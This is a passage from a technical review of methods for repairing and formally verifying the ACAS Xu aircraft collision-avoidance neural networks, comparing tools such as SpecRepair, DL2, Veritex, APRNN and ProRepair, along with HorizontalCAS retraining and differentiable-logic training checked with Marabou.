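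The patched networks' average score error of 1996 points to a more serious weakness, since it exceeds φ1's limit of 1500 on the COC score. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues explain that nRepair is designed to preserve the right advisory but not the scores. ACAS Xu sums scores over several possible states, so errors this large could change the decision even where the patched network ranks the advisories correctly for each state.

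SpecRepair's agreement figure for N2,7 looks wrong. The repaired network agrees with the original on only 14.5% of inputs, yet its score error is 0.15, about the same as for networks with 99% agreement. In the 2021 results, DL2 and nRepair also had between 14% and 15% agreement on this network. Three such different methods are unlikely to have damaged it to the same extent, so the fault was probably in the test data for N2,7. This figure barely affects the median.

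### Why DL2 repaired three networks, or 32

DL2 did far worse than SpecRepair in the 2022 results, the only direct test of DL2 on ACAS Xu among these studies. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues think the likely reasons are that DL2 has a built-in cross-entropy loss and stops only after a large number of iterations. When they instead used the task's own loss, which matches the scores, DL2 repaired nothing.

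Cross-entropy does not fix the sizes of the scores, which could account for DL2's score error of 6.03. It does not explain why φ2 stayed violated, since ART's 2019 version also used cross-entropy and could still train networks to satisfy φ2. The missing stopping rule is a more plausible cause, because a network that satisfies the property halfway through training may violate it again later. The version with the task's own loss also failed, which suggests that cross-entropy was not the main problem.

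The 2021 version of the same comparison gives a different result. DL2 repaired 32 of the 33 φ2 networks, four more than SpecRepair, and the final check again used ERAN.

| φ2 results for DL2 | 2021 version | 2022 version |
|---|---|---|
| Networks repaired | 32 of 33 | 3 of 33 |
| Median agreement with the original | 96.8% | 93.4% |
| Median score error | 0.26 | 6.03 |

In 2021, DL2 repaired all five φ2 networks that SpecRepair failed to repair, but its repairs varied in quality. Excluding N2,7, whose test data are doubtful, five of the repaired networks agreed with their originals on less than a third of inputs. N5,8 agreed on only 15.0%, which made it useless as a replacement even though it was proven to satisfy φ2.

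The 2021 and 2022 experiments seem to have tested different things under the name DL2. In 2021, Bauer-Marquart and colleagues extracted DL2's repair step and added their own verification step. The low score error suggests that this version was trained to match the original scores. The 2022 experiments appear to have used the DL2 tool much as its developers released it. If so, DL2's loss could remove φ2 violations within a suitable repair loop, and most of the 2022 failures came from the rest of the tool.

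The weight on the property loss may have mattered as well. SpecRepair raises its weights until each counterexample is gone, while DL2 uses one fixed weight. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues tried five fixed weights for DL2 on 100 repair tasks for a digit-recognition network. DL2 succeeded on ten, and on eight of those only one of the five weights worked. On a network that classifies small colour photographs, DL2 succeeded on all 100 tasks and SpecRepair on 88, although DL2's networks were less accurate (a median of 61.8% against 69.6%) and took about six times as long to repair. Because DL2's success rate differed so much between the two networks, it is probably sensitive to its settings.

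SpecRepair's penalty is also a logical formula translated into a loss, so both tools trained on a logic loss, and "3 against 28" is not a result about logic-based losses in general. Besides their translations, the tools differed in how they found and weighted counterexamples, what prediction loss they used and when they stopped. A comparison of the two translations would have to keep everything else the same, and neither version of the experiment did.

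Bauer-Marquart and colleagues also designed one of the competing tools. That is common in this field and no reason to suspect bad faith, but researchers usually have more practice getting good results from their own method than from someone else's. The change from 32 repairs to three shows how much the setup can matter. Their own approach also benefited from better use of the verifier. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, a later paper with some of the same authors, reports more ACAS Xu repairs than any tool achieved in the 2022 comparison.

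## Fine-tuning on exact unsafe regions and worst counterexamples (2021–2025)

A counterexample is a single input, but it usually belongs to a region of inputs that all violate the property. SpecRepair trained on individual counterexamples and relied on later rounds to find any violations left in the region. In *Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis*, Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues instead computed every violating input before each round of training. They released the code as part of the Veritex tool.

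### Computing the whole unsafe set

A ReLU network's input region divides into cells. Within each cell, the same hidden units are on and each score is a linear function of the inputs. For each cell, Veritex computes the exact set of outputs the network can produce, finds the part that violates the property, and traces that part back to the inputs that produce it. The result is a list of small polytopes (flat-sided shapes) that together contain every counterexample, so an empty list proves that the property holds.

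The property loss uses the corners of these polytopes. If $x_{k,j}$ is corner $j$ of unsafe polytope $k$, the loss is

$$L_u(\theta) = \sum_k \sum_j \; \min_{\hat y \text{ allowed}} \lVert f_\theta(x_{k,j}) - \hat y \rVert$$

which adds up the distances from the network's outputs to the nearest outputs that the property allows. For φ2, this is the same distance that ART uses. Yang and colleagues aim very slightly past the nearest allowed output, so that the new output is clearly on the allowed side. The main difference from ART is where the two methods measure the distance. ART uses bounds that may include impossible scores, while Veritex uses scores that the network really produces.

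Yang and colleagues state that the corners always include the worst violation. This is true for a property with a single comparison, but not always for φ2, where the smallest of four gaps sets the distance. Suppose COC leads WL by 0.1 and SL by 0.5 at one corner, WL by 0.5 and SL by 0.1 at another, and the remaining turns by much more at both. The smallest gap is 0.1 at both corners but 0.3 halfway between them. The mistake doesn't affect the proofs, because training stops only when a new analysis finds no unsafe polytope.

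The method runs for up to 100 rounds, each consisting of one exact analysis and 200 epochs of training. Yang and colleagues tested one version that minimizes only the property loss and another, which they call minimal repair, that adds a prediction loss on 10,000 random inputs labelled by the original network. They ran minimal repair with six settings per network and kept the best result.

### Thirty-five repaired networks

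Both versions repaired all 35 networks that Yang and colleagues found unsafe. Veritex's own exact analysis proved the repaired networks safe. The table shows how often each repaired network agreed with its original on 5,000 inputs drawn uniformly at random.

| Method | Networks repaired | Lowest agreement | Mean agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ART without splitting | 33 of 35 | 88.74% | 94.87% |
| ART with splitting | 35 of 35 | 90.38% | 96.23% |
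| Veritex, property loss only | 35 of 35 | 98.66% | 99.74% |
| Veritex, with prediction loss | 35 of 35 | 99.38% | 99.83% |

A mean of 99.74% corresponds to 13 changed advisories among 5,000 test inputs, compared with about 190 for ART with splitting. The prediction loss gives only a small advantage, some of which must come from choosing the best of six runs.

The 35 repaired networks include N1,9, which violated φ7 before repair, and N2,9, which violated φ8. No tool in the 2022 SpecRepair comparison obtained a proof for either. These two repairs matter more than the other 33 because they concern advisories the aircraft would have received. Yang and colleagues don't list agreement by network, but the lowest figure in the table for all 35 is 99.38%, so these two agree with their originals on at least that share of the test inputs.

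Veritex's slowest repairs by far were N1,9, which took about two hours on a ten-core desktop processor, and N2,9, which took about one hour. They were slow because φ7 and φ8 cover such large regions. ART with splitting took about 90 seconds for each. On the other 33 networks, Veritex was usually a little faster than ART, with a mean of 65.5 seconds against 89.2.

Yang and colleagues attribute ART's lower agreement to its loose bounds. That is plausible, but their experiment doesn't separate the effect of the bounds from other causes. In their runs, ART's agreement fell sharply at the start, in some cases below 20%, and then recovered. A network that has to relearn that much from 10,000 inputs will probably lose some agreement however tight the bounds are. Their plots for N2,1 show that Veritex left the scores almost unchanged in the regions of φ3 and φ4, two properties that N2,1 already satisfied,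 while ART shifted the scores throughout those regions.

Leino and colleagues measured only about 94% agreement for ART. They may have run it without splitting, since the result here for that setting is close to theirs.

The count of 35 unsafe networks is one more than the 34 worked out earlier. The extra network is probably N5,3. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, a 2023 paper by Boetius, Leue and Sutter, lists 34 networks that violate φ2, including N5,3, and adding N1,9 gives 35. All of the paper's repairs of N5,3 changed its scores, by 0.04 on average, so the program had apparently found a counterexample. If that counterexample is genuine, 35 is the right count, and either Reluplex's only proof of φ2 or one of Neurify's two corrections is wrong.

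### Does the repair loop ever end?

Exact analysis takes a lot of computation, and most repair tools still alternate between correcting counterexamples and searching for new ones. This process does not by itself guarantee that the rounds will end.

Boetius and colleagues studied the question by writing repair as a robust optimization problem, one whose constraints must hold for every possible value of some uncertain quantity. Here that quantity is the input:

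$$\min_\theta J(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f_{\text{sat}}(f_\theta(x)) \ge 0 \ \text{ for every } x \in B$$

$J$ is the prediction loss or the size of the weight change, $f_{\text{sat}}$ is SpecRepair's satisfaction function, and $B$ is the property's box. The box contains infinitely many inputs, so there are infinitely many constraints. The repair loop replaces them with a finite list, to which it adds one constraint per round.

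If the loop ends, and each round truly minimized $J$, the final network is the best possible repair. It satisfies every constraint in the full problem and is optimal for a shorter list of them, so no network that satisfies them all can do better. (Training by gradient descent seldom reaches an exact minimum, so SpecRepair's networks need not be optimal.)

Whether the loop ends depends on the model and on the input region:

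- **Linear models: yes.** The worst violation in a box is always at a corner, and a box with five inputs has 32 corners. After at most 32 counterexamples, the verifier has to return a corner that is already on the list, where the model complies.
- **A single ReLU or sigmoid unit: yes.** Changing one input at a time, always in the direction that doesn't reduce the violation, leads from any worst input to a corner that is just as bad.
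- **ReLU networks with an unbounded input region: not always.** Boetius and colleagues constructed networks on which the loop can run forever.
- **ReLU networks with a bounded input region: unknown.** This is the case that matters for ACAS Xu. φ2 sets no upper limit on distance, but each network accepts only a bounded range of inputs, so its region is bounded too.

One of their unbounded examples has a single weight $\theta$ and a single input $x$. The property requires

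$$\max(0, \theta - x) + \max(0, -\theta) - 1 \ge 0 \quad \text{for every } x$$

and the objective prefers $\theta$ to be zero or more. Suppose $\theta$ starts at 0. The verifier can return $x = 0$, and the cheapest correction is to raise $\theta$ to 1. Then $x = 1$ is a counterexample, so $\theta$ rises to 2, and so on without end. Setting $\theta = -1$ would have satisfied the property everywhere, but the loop moves further from it each time. In a bounded region $x$ could not keep growing, so this construction doesn't carry over to the ACAS Xu properties.

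The proofs for linear models don't apply to networks with several layers either, because the worst input can lie anywhere in the box and can move whenever the weights change.

### How fixing one input breaks another

Changing a weight affects the scores at every input where the units that follow it are on. This especially affects φ2 because it allows different turns to outscore COC in different parts of the box.

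In an invented example, a hidden unit adds twice its output to SL's score and subtracts twice its output from SR's. At input A, COC scores 0.15 above SL and further above the other turns, so the network violates φ2. At input B, SR scores 0.1 above COC and the other turns score far below both, so the network complies. If training raises the unit's output by 0.1 at both inputs, SL rises by 0.2 at A, which corrects the violation. But SR also falls by 0.2 at B, which leaves COC with the highest score and makes B a counterexample.

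If the verifier returns B in the next round, the tool adds it to the list, and training must make the network satisfy the property at both inputs. The list prevents old counterexamples from coming back, but new ones can still appear elsewhere in the box.

Boetius and colleagues proved that the loop may never end if the verifier can return any counterexample instead of the worst one. In their example, a model must satisfy $\theta - x \ge 0$ for every $x$ from 0 to 1, with $\theta$ as close to zero as possible. The worst counterexample is $x = 1$, so one correction is enough if the verifier returns it. But the verifier could return 1/6, then 1/4, then 3/10, and so on, approaching 1/2 from below. Each correction would raise $\theta$ only to the latest counterexample, so $\theta$ would never reach 1.

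This failure depends on each correction being no larger than necessary. SpecRepair requires a margin of 0.0001, so in this example every correction would have to raise $\theta$ by more than that, and the loop would end within 10,000 rounds. This doesn't prove that the loop ends for networks, but it suggests that the margin helps it end as well as preventing ties.

### Worst counterexamples against quick ones

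To test whether the theoretical problem arises in practice, Boetius and colleagues repaired φ2 on 34 ACAS Xu networks. They used SpecRepair's penalty method in every run and varied only how they found counterexamples. In one set of runs, the verifier, a modified version of ERAN rather than Marabou, searched until it found the worst counterexample. In a second set, it stopped at the first one. A third set used SpecAttack, SpecRepair's fast search, and ran the verifier only when SpecAttack found no more counterexamples. Every method returned one counterexample at a time, and each repair had three hours on a 28-core server.

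| Counterexamples used | Repaired and proved by ERAN | Median agreement with the original | Median score error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst, from the verifier | 28 of 34 | 99.6% | 0.10 |
| First found by the verifier | 34 of 34 | 99.5% | 0.11 |
| SpecAttack search, then the verifier | 34 of 34 | 99.6% | 0.11 |

Using the worst counterexamples is safer in theory and usually led to a repair in fewer rounds, but finding them took so long that stopping at the first counterexample was faster on most networks. All six failures (N2,2, N2,5, N2,7, N3,9, N4,6 and N4,7) were timeouts. No run showed the endless series of rounds that the theory allows.

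SpecAttack found counterexamples about ten times as fast as the verifier in its quicker mode, but the whole repair sped up by less than that would suggest. Using SpecAttack sometimes led to extra repair rounds or produced a network that took the verifier longer to prove safe. A projected-gradient search from ten random starting points generally found no ACAS Xu counterexamples, so training that relied on such a search would have had almost none to correct.

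Boetius and colleagues compared each repaired network with its original on a grid of more than 24 million points, or about 30 values for each of the five inputs, after removing counterexamples. Their agreement figures are therefore more informative than those from a few thousand random inputs. Most networks kept at least 99% of their advisories. The lowest figure is 14.5%, for N2,7 in the SpecAttack runs, the same as in the 2022 comparison. It is probably an error here too, because the average score error was only 0.16, and N2,7 kept 99.5% of its advisories when the verifier supplied the counterexamples. The next lowest were N4,9, at about 96.5%, and N3,9, at 97.5%. Even a network that kept 99.5% of its advisories gave a different one at about 120,000 grid points, nearly all of them in places where φ2 required no change.

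SpecRepair had repaired 28 networks for φ2 in the 2022 comparison. Boetius and colleagues attribute the improvement to how the tool works with the verifier, so SpecRepair's earlier failures probably had little to do with its loss. They did not attempt φ7 or φ8.

### Guaranteed edits without a property loss

Some repair methods turn the requirement into constraints on the weights, or on a small network added to the original, instead of using a property loss.

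REASSURE, the method in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, adds a patch to each linear cell that contains a violation. The patch corrects the scores inside the cell and fades to zero just outside it, so inputs further away keep exactly the same scores, whereas changing the network's weights can alter scores far from the violation. The method is hard to use when many cells contain violations. In *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Tao, Nawas and colleagues (2023) give a formula for the size of a patch, which comes to 1,831 extra numbers per cell for an ACAS Xu network, so eight patches would more than double the network's size. They also consider it impractical even to list all the violating cells in a large region.

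PRDNN, a 2021 method by Sotoudeh and Thakur, makes two copies of the network, one to determine which units are on and the other to compute the scores. Editing a single layer of the second copy changes the scores linearly, so a linear program can find the smallest edit that satisfies the property. PRDNN can repair whole regions only when they are two-dimensional slices, but most of the ACAS Xu boxes vary in all five inputs.

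Tao and colleagues removed this limit with APRNN, which edits the original network without adding anything to it. APRNN chooses weights that keep the same hidden units active at every corner of a small region. The network is then linear across the region, so correct scores at the corners guarantee correct scores everywhere in it.

They tested APRNN on N2,9 with φ1, φ2, φ3, φ4 and φ8 together. In one experiment they repaired the network only on 24 small boxes that contained violations, and also required a single advisory throughout each box. The repair took 56 seconds and corrected all of the 169,625 other violating points they tested. But of nearly 284 million points where the original network had complied, the repaired network broke a property at 0.60%, or about 1.7 million points, all outside the 24 boxes covered by the guarantee. They also ran PRDNN on 1,368 points sampled from the same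 boxes. It corrected 92.58% of the other violating points and broke 0.45% of the compliant ones, and its repaired network still had violations inside the boxes.

In another experiment, Tao and colleagues covered the full regions of all five properties with 27,600 small pieces. APRNN repaired N2,9 in 102 seconds, and the construction guarantees that no violation of the five properties remains. Every tool in the SpecRepair comparison had failed on this combination. Tao and colleagues report no agreement figure for this network, so the effect of the repair on its other advisories is unknown. The experiment with 24 boxes is a reason to measure agreement before using the network.

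*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces ProRepair, a tool that keeps a network's last layers fixed and adjusts the earlier ones. Given a counterexample, ProRepair looks for a small box of hidden-unit values for which the last layers are certain to give acceptable scores. Gradient descent then moves the counterexample's hidden values towards the centre of that box, so the loss is a distance between hidden values rather than a measure of how badly the scores break the property. ProRepair then tries to prove the property with output bounds, splits any region where the proof fails, and repeats. For difficult cases it also calls β-CROWN, a complete verifier.

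ProRepair succeeded on all 36 networks in φ2's scope, taking 0.9 to 21 seconds each, while APRNN succeeded on eight in the same test. However, the property Ma and colleagues describe requires COC to have the *lowest* score throughout φ2's region, while φ2 requires only that COC not have the highest. This difference is unlikely to be a writing error, because ProRepair accepts only comparisons joined by "and", and φ2 joins its comparisons with "or". The 36 networks also include N3,3 and N4,2, which already satisfy φ2.

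The different requirement may explain why APRNN failed on N2,9 here after succeeding in Tao and colleagues' experiment. The way the region was divided may also have contributed, since Ma and colleagues describe a much coarser division, into just over 500 pieces.

The stricter property implies φ2 and benefits the aircraft more because it rules out every needless turn in the region. But it may override turns that the lookup table advises by design, because the table penalizes returning to COC after a turn. Ma and colleagues give no agreement figures for ACAS Xu, so their results don't show how many advisories changed elsewhere.

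## Working without the original training data (2023–2026)

The repairs described so far measured accuracy against the original networks, because the lookup table behind those networks is not public. With HorizontalCAS, the open-source substitute, anyone can generate the tables and compare a network with them directly. But these tables describe simpler encounters, and only one of the ten properties applies to the HorizontalCAS networks without changes.

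### What carries over to HorizontalCAS

HorizontalCAS is based on early versions of ACAS Xu and of ACAS Xa, the version for large manned aircraft. It gives the same five advisories as ACAS Xu but chooses the one with the highest score instead of the lowest. Because both aircraft fly at fixed speeds, its networks take only the intruder's distance, direction and heading as inputs.

For the master's thesis *Deep Learning Meets Formal Methods* at the University of Padua, Muraro (2025) trained 40 networks on these tables, one for each combination of five previous advisories and eight values of τ between 0 and 60 seconds. Each network had 53,792 training examples, exactly the number of points in the grid that Jia and Rinard list for HorizontalCAS (32 distances × 41 directions × 41 headings). Each training set therefore appears to include every table entry for its previous advisory and τ.

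HorizontalCAS fixes the ownship speed at 200 feet per second, which rules out seven of the ten properties. φ1 to φ4, φ8 and φ10 require an ownship speed of at least 600 feet per second, and φ9 requires one of at most 150. φ7 concerns a τ of 100 seconds, which HorizontalCAS does not cover, and φ6 extends to 62,000 feet, while the HorizontalCAS table stops at 56,000. Only φ5 can be tested, if "lowest score" is changed to "highest score".

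With a table this small, a network can also be checked without a verifier. Jia and Rinard round every input to the nearest table point before it enters the network, so there are only finitely many inputs to try. Their modified table, with several speeds for each aircraft, has 860,672 points per network. One processor core evaluated a small network on all of them in 0.384 seconds. Property φ9 covers only 60 of these points, and checking them took 0.002 seconds, while the ReluVal verifier took 0.622 seconds on the same network without rounding. On a larger network, ReluVal took 171 seconds and checking the 60 points still took 0.002 seconds. The result holds only if the aircraft also rounds its inputs.

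### Turning counterexamples into training data

In 2024, Zavatteri, Bresolin and Navarin, in *Automated Synthesis of Certified Neural Networks*, proposed a repair loop that needs no property loss. (Zavatteri and Bresolin later supervised Muraro's thesis.) The loop has four steps:

1. Train a network on the data.
2. Search for a counterexample with a solver. If none exists, stop.
3. Keep the counterexample's input, and find the nearest set of scores that would satisfy the property.
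4. Add that input and those scores to the training data, along with randomly varied copies that also satisfy the property. Return to step 1.

Step 3 is a quadratic program, a standard type of optimization problem. If SR must have the highest score, as in φ5 on HorizontalCAS, the program looks for the smallest changes $s_i$ to the scores $y_i$:

$$\min \sum_i s_i^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i + s_i \le y_{SR} + s_{SR} \ \text{ for every other advisory } i$$

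Suppose a network scores WR at 0.9, SR at 0.7 and the other three advisories below 0.4. The nearest acceptable scores put WR and SR both at 0.8. ART uses the size of this change as its loss, but recalculates it whenever the weights change. This loop instead sets a target once and trains all five scores towards it with the ordinary prediction loss. The target here is a tie, so only the varied copies can give SR a lead.

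Zavatteri and colleagues tested the loop on a robot. Their dataset has 11,050 examples in which people rated how appropriate eight household actions would be in a given scene. One property required mopping the floor to rank last whenever a child was within 0.6 metres. They tried five network shapes at three learning rates, and all 15 combinations satisfied the property after 16 to 65 rounds, with little change in prediction error. A second property, which compared the network's ratings of two different scenes, took 2 to 136 rounds. The slowest run lasted more than 14 hours, and its prediction error rose from 0.06 to 0.161. They used Gurobi, a general-purpose optimizer, for the proofs.

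They also argue that the loop ends with high probability, because learning theory shows that a finite number of examples is enough to learn the required function. This argument seems weak, because such results assume examples drawn independently from a fixed distribution and guarantee only a low error rate. The loop gets its examples from a solver that searches for failures, and it needs an error rate of zero. Boetius and colleagues treat whether such a loop ends as an open question for ReLU networks with a bounded input region.

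### Forty networks and eight properties

Muraro applied the loop to HorizontalCAS, with Marabou as the verifier and a version of Julian and colleagues' asymmetric loss as the prediction loss. Each network had 248 hidden units in five layers and trained for 1,000 epochs before the first check. Muraro kept the existing weights and trained for one more epoch per round, whereas Zavatteri and colleagues started each round with a new random network. Each counterexample added ten training examples, all with the same input and slightly different scores.

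Muraro adapted eight properties by dropping the speed conditions and changing some of the regions. The table labels the adapted properties P1 to P8 because the thesis reuses the original labels, φ1 to φ8. The last column shows the percentage-point drop in the network's agreement with the HorizontalCAS table.

| Property | Intruder | Required advisory | Networks retrained | Mean rounds | Mean fall in agreement |
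|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 (from φ5) | Near, ahead to the left | SR | 39 of 40 | 11 | 0.9 |
| P2 (from φ3) | Straight ahead, approaching | Any turn | 0 of 40 | – | – |
| P3 (from φ10) | Far away, on the left | COC | 14 of 40 | 3 | 1.0 |
| P4 (from φ9) | Nearby, on the right; previous advisory WR | SL | 8 of 8 | 44 | 2.0 |
| P5 | Far away, ahead | COC | 40 of 40 | 7 | 1.2 |
| P6 (P1 reversed) | Near, ahead to the right | SL | 5 of 40 | 13 | 0.4 |
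| P7 (P3 reversed) | Far away, on the right | COC | 15 of 40 | 2 | 0.7 |
| P8 (P4 reversed) | Nearby, on the left; previous advisory WL | SR | 8 of 8 | 45 | 1.3 |
| All except P4 and P8 | | | 40 of 40 | 14 | 1.3 |

Marabou proved every property on every network in its scope, with no timeouts. A round of training and verification usually took a few seconds. Early versions of Marabou needed hours on the original networks, but the queries here were much easier because there were only three inputs and the heading was almost constant in all but one of the regions.

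The thesis reports the losses of agreement in "percentage points", such as 0.0087 for P1, but its tables list agreement as fractions, so the true fall for P1 is 0.87 points. With six properties at once, mean agreement fell from 98.9% to 97.6%, so the share of advisories that differ from the table more than doubled. The worst case was the network for WL and τ = 30, where agreement fell from 99.5% to 91.4%. The training set seems to be the whole slice, so these figures probably measure agreement on the table points used for training.

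Hardly any of the lost agreement comes from the properties themselves. A fall of 0.87 points is about 470 table entries, but P1's region covers at most 32, because it contains only one of the grid's directions and one of its headings. The number of rounds doesn't explain the loss either. For P3, the network for SR and τ = 20 lost 1.1 points after a single round, which added ten examples to 53,792. For P1, the network for WL and τ = 40 went through 57 rounds and lost less than half a point. Restarting the training may cause most of the loss. Training for one more epoch on only the old data would test this, but Muraro reports no such run.

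The number of rounds also varies a lot by chance. The network that took 57 rounds to satisfy P1 alone took only six to satisfy P1 and five other properties together.

### Are these the right properties?

P4 and P8 took by far the most rounds, which Muraro attributes to their conflict with the table, but the table may well be right. φ9 covers an intruder 8 to 23 degrees to the right of the ownship's nose, while P4, as the thesis states it, covers every direction from 40 degrees to the right round to directly behind, at distances of 2,000 to 5,000 feet. The intruder is flying in the opposite direction, so if it is behind the ownship, it is already moving away, and if it is ahead, it will pass roughly 1,300 feet or more to the side even if neither aircraft turns. HorizontalCAS counts a near mid-air collision only within 500 feet. Marabou proved that the retrained networks advise a strong left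 turn in all these encounters, but most of those turns look unnecessary.

The heading ranges raise a different problem. φ5 covers headings from −π to −π + 0.005, and P1 covers π to π + 0.005. These are the same directions, but the network receives them as different numbers. The table's headings stop at π, so P1's region lies just outside the range of the training data, except at exactly π. A system that keeps its angles between −π and π would never produce headings above π. Every other property except P2 has the same problem.

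This may also explain an odd result. P1 and P6 are meant to be mirror images, yet 39 networks violated P1 and only five violated P6. A true mirror image would reverse the heading too, so P6 would need headings near −π. (P3 and P7 have the same flaw, but similar numbers of networks violated them.)

### A plan to keep training safe

In 2023, Kheterpal and Jeannin, in *Towards a study of performance for safe neural network training*, proposed to measure what it costs to enforce safety during training instead of afterwards. They chose the original ACAS Xu compression task and planned to compare three methods:

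- **An unsafety penalty.** The loss would include the distance between the regions where the network gives each advisory and the regions where that advisory is safe. They mention differentiable logics as a possible way to write such a penalty.
- **An exploration budget.** The network could break the properties for a set number of training steps. If it still broke them after that, training would restart from the last safe weights.
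- **Direct changes to the weights.** A verifier would compute the range of possible outputs, and the program would adjust the final layer to move that whole range into the safe area.

Kheterpal and Jeannin planned to compare each network's loss with that of an unconstrained network, count the properties proved and measure the training time. Their paper describes work in progress and reports no results. It also proposes measuring the loss against the original ACAS Xu table but does not explain how they would get access to it.

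### Logic losses checked with Marabou

Another group of researchers has used the specification language Vehicle to combine differentiable logics with Marabou, but on other networks. From one specification, Vehicle can generate a training loss, translate the property into Marabou queries, run them and pass the result to Agda, a program for checking mathematical proofs. In principle this removes the risk of training on one property and verifying a slightly different one.

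The published experiments did not use Vehicle for training. Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2024), in *Comparing differentiable logics for learning with logical constraints*, trained their networks with their own code and used Vehicle only to run Marabou. Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025), in *A Generalised Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, note that Vehicle's training method was not yet final. They tested their drone controller, the stand-in for ACAS Xu, only with random samples and a gradient search. The controller has six inputs and only 96 hidden units, so Marabou could probably have checked at least some of its properties.

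The 2024 experiments used MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. The property required the correct digit's score to stay at 3 or above when every pixel could change by up to 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1. After training with DL2 or a fuzzy logic, a gradient search found no violations at all. Marabou then checked 500 images, with 30 seconds for each:

| Training | Proved | Violated | Timed out |
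|---|---|---|---|
| No property loss | 0 | 500 | 0 |
| DL2 | 73 | 283 | 144 |
| Fuzzy logic | 27 | 266 | 207 |

Flinkow and colleagues report success rates of 20.5% for DL2 and 9.2% for the fuzzy-logic loss, excluding timeouts. Over all 500 images, the rates are 14.6% and 5.4%. Both losses helped, but the search had missed violations on more than half of the images.

### QLL and the fuzzy logics

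The 2026 study by Flinkow and colleagues tested a stricter property on MNIST, which required the correct digit to keep the highest score when each pixel changed by up to 0.2. They compared QLL, their own logic, with DL2, four fuzzy logics and STL, which came from work on control systems. The table gives averages over five training runs. For each logic, the search used the same loss as training.

| Training | Search found no violation | Proved by Marabou | Undecided after 30 seconds |
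|---|---|---|---|
| QLL | 67.7% | 46.0% | 30.0% |
| DL2 | 70.4% | 10.4% | 26.4% |
| STL | 68.5% | 0% | 4.0% |
| Four fuzzy logics | 92.3–94.7% | 0% | 0.2–0.5% |

Networks trained with fuzzy-logic losses did best when tested by a search using those same losses and worst when checked with Marabou. Marabou found a counterexample for nearly every image, so timeouts don't explain the difference. The fuzzy-logic losses are constant in parts of the input region, so the search had no gradient to follow there and rarely found violations to use in training.

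QLL's lead over DL2 is less certain than it looks from the averages, because results varied widely between runs. The standard deviation was 23.2 points for QLL and 21.6 for DL2. DL2's mean was 10.4, so with five runs, one run must have produced nearly all of its proofs.

QLL replaces the maximum and minimum with smooth approximations. Its loss for "or" is

$$-\frac{1}{p}\log \sum_i e^{-p\,a_i}$$

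where $a_i$ is the amount by which comparison $i$ fails, and a higher $p$ brings the formula closer to the true minimum. The digit property uses only "and", but φ2 uses "or", where this approximation errs in the unsafe direction. Suppose COC scores 0.2 above all four turns, which violates φ2. With $p = 5$, the value used in the table, the loss is $0.2 - \tfrac{1}{5}\log 4 \approx -0.08$. A negative value in QLL normally means that the scores satisfy the property. Training would continue to lower the loss, so this need not prevent a repair, but nobody should treat a negative loss as a sign that φ2 holds.

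The study's closest match to φ2 is an experiment on photographs of dice. One property, which combines "and" with "or", required the network to predict exactly one of each pair of opposite faces. Marabou proved it for 14.7% of the test images after training with QLL, 10.6% with STL and 3.2% with DL2, compared with 6.2% with no property loss. Flinkow and colleagues call their experiments purely demonstrative.

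### Why image results are weak evidence for ACAS Xu

Proving a property for 46% of images is a useful improvement, since each image has its own small region and a network can pass on some and fail on others. There is no equivalent for φ2, because it has one region per network and a single counterexample anywhere in that region means failure.

The prediction loss also helps more with images than with ACAS Xu, because every image region surrounds a labelled example. The ACAS Xu boxes contain few or no training points, and the table's best-scoring advisory there may be one that the property forbids.

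The search for violations may not transfer from MNIST to ACAS Xu either. A gradient search easily finds violations in an ordinary MNIST network, but when Boetius and colleagues ran one on the ACAS Xu networks, it generally found none.

None of these studies trains an ACAS Xu or HorizontalCAS network with a differentiable logic and then checks it with Marabou, either directly or through Vehicle. Someone may have done so elsewhere, but the lack of the original training data is no longer a good reason not to try. Muraro has published code that trains HorizontalCAS networks and runs Marabou on them, and the 2025 training library from Flinkow and colleagues accepts input boxes of any size. Adding a logic loss to Muraro's loop would show whether training with the loss takes fewer rounds than training with generated data, and whether the networks stay closer to the table. Testing φ2 would still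 require using the original 45 networks' scores as targets.

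## Agreement with the original lookup tables (2026)

The 45 networks were built to imitate a lookup table, but the groups that repaired them had no access to it. Most of these groups, including Bauer-Marquart and colleagues, measured agreement with the original networks instead. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* also took its training targets from the original network and used the asymmetric loss that penalizes a change of advisory most heavily. Training therefore discouraged changes to the original network's advisories, including any that were wrong.

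These agreement figures do limit how far a repair can have moved from the table. Two networks can differ in their agreement with the table only at inputs where they give different advisories. If $b$ is the repaired network's agreement with the original, then on the same inputs

$$|a_{\text{repaired}} - a_{\text{original}}| \le 1 - b$$

where each $a$ is a network's agreement with the table. A network that keeps 99.5% of the original's advisories is therefore at most half a percentage point closer to the table than the original was, or half a point further away. Whether that is good enough depends on how well the original matched the table.

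### What random inputs miss

Leino and colleagues' self-correcting networks agreed with the originals on 100% of test inputs. The corrected system must give a different advisory from the original wherever N1,9 breaks φ7, which forbids strong turns, or N2,9 breaks φ8, which allows only WL and COC. Leino and colleagues attribute the full agreement to the fact that none of the 5,000 test inputs per network triggered such a violation.

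For φ8 this is unsurprising, because its region fills only about 0.1% of N2,9's input space. About five of the 5,000 test inputs would fall in that region, and the network violates the property in only part of it. But φ7 covers the whole input space of N1,9, so any of the 5,000 inputs could have violated it, and none did. The violations of φ7 probably fill less than 0.06% of the space. A test of this size could not detect the fault or the effect of fixing it.

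Random inputs also contain too many easy cases, because the right advisory in most encounters is COC. If COC were right for 95% of inputs, a program that always output COC would agree with the table 95% of the time and never prevent a collision. Small losses of agreement are hard to interpret for the same reason. In this example, a repair that changes 0.5% of all advisories changes one turn in ten if every change replaces a turn.

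### An exact copy of the tables

In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) compressed the advisories in the ACAS Xu tables without approximation, compared five of the original networks with the tables, and checked the ten properties on the tables themselves.

A binary decision diagram is a chart of yes-or-no questions. For example, a chart might answer "yes" when $y$ is true and at least one of $x$ and $z$ is true. It needs four questions if it asks about $x$, then $y$, then $z$, because $y$ has to appear in two places, but only three if it starts with $y$. Merging identical parts of a chart makes it smaller without changing any answer, and a good order of questions leaves more parts to merge.

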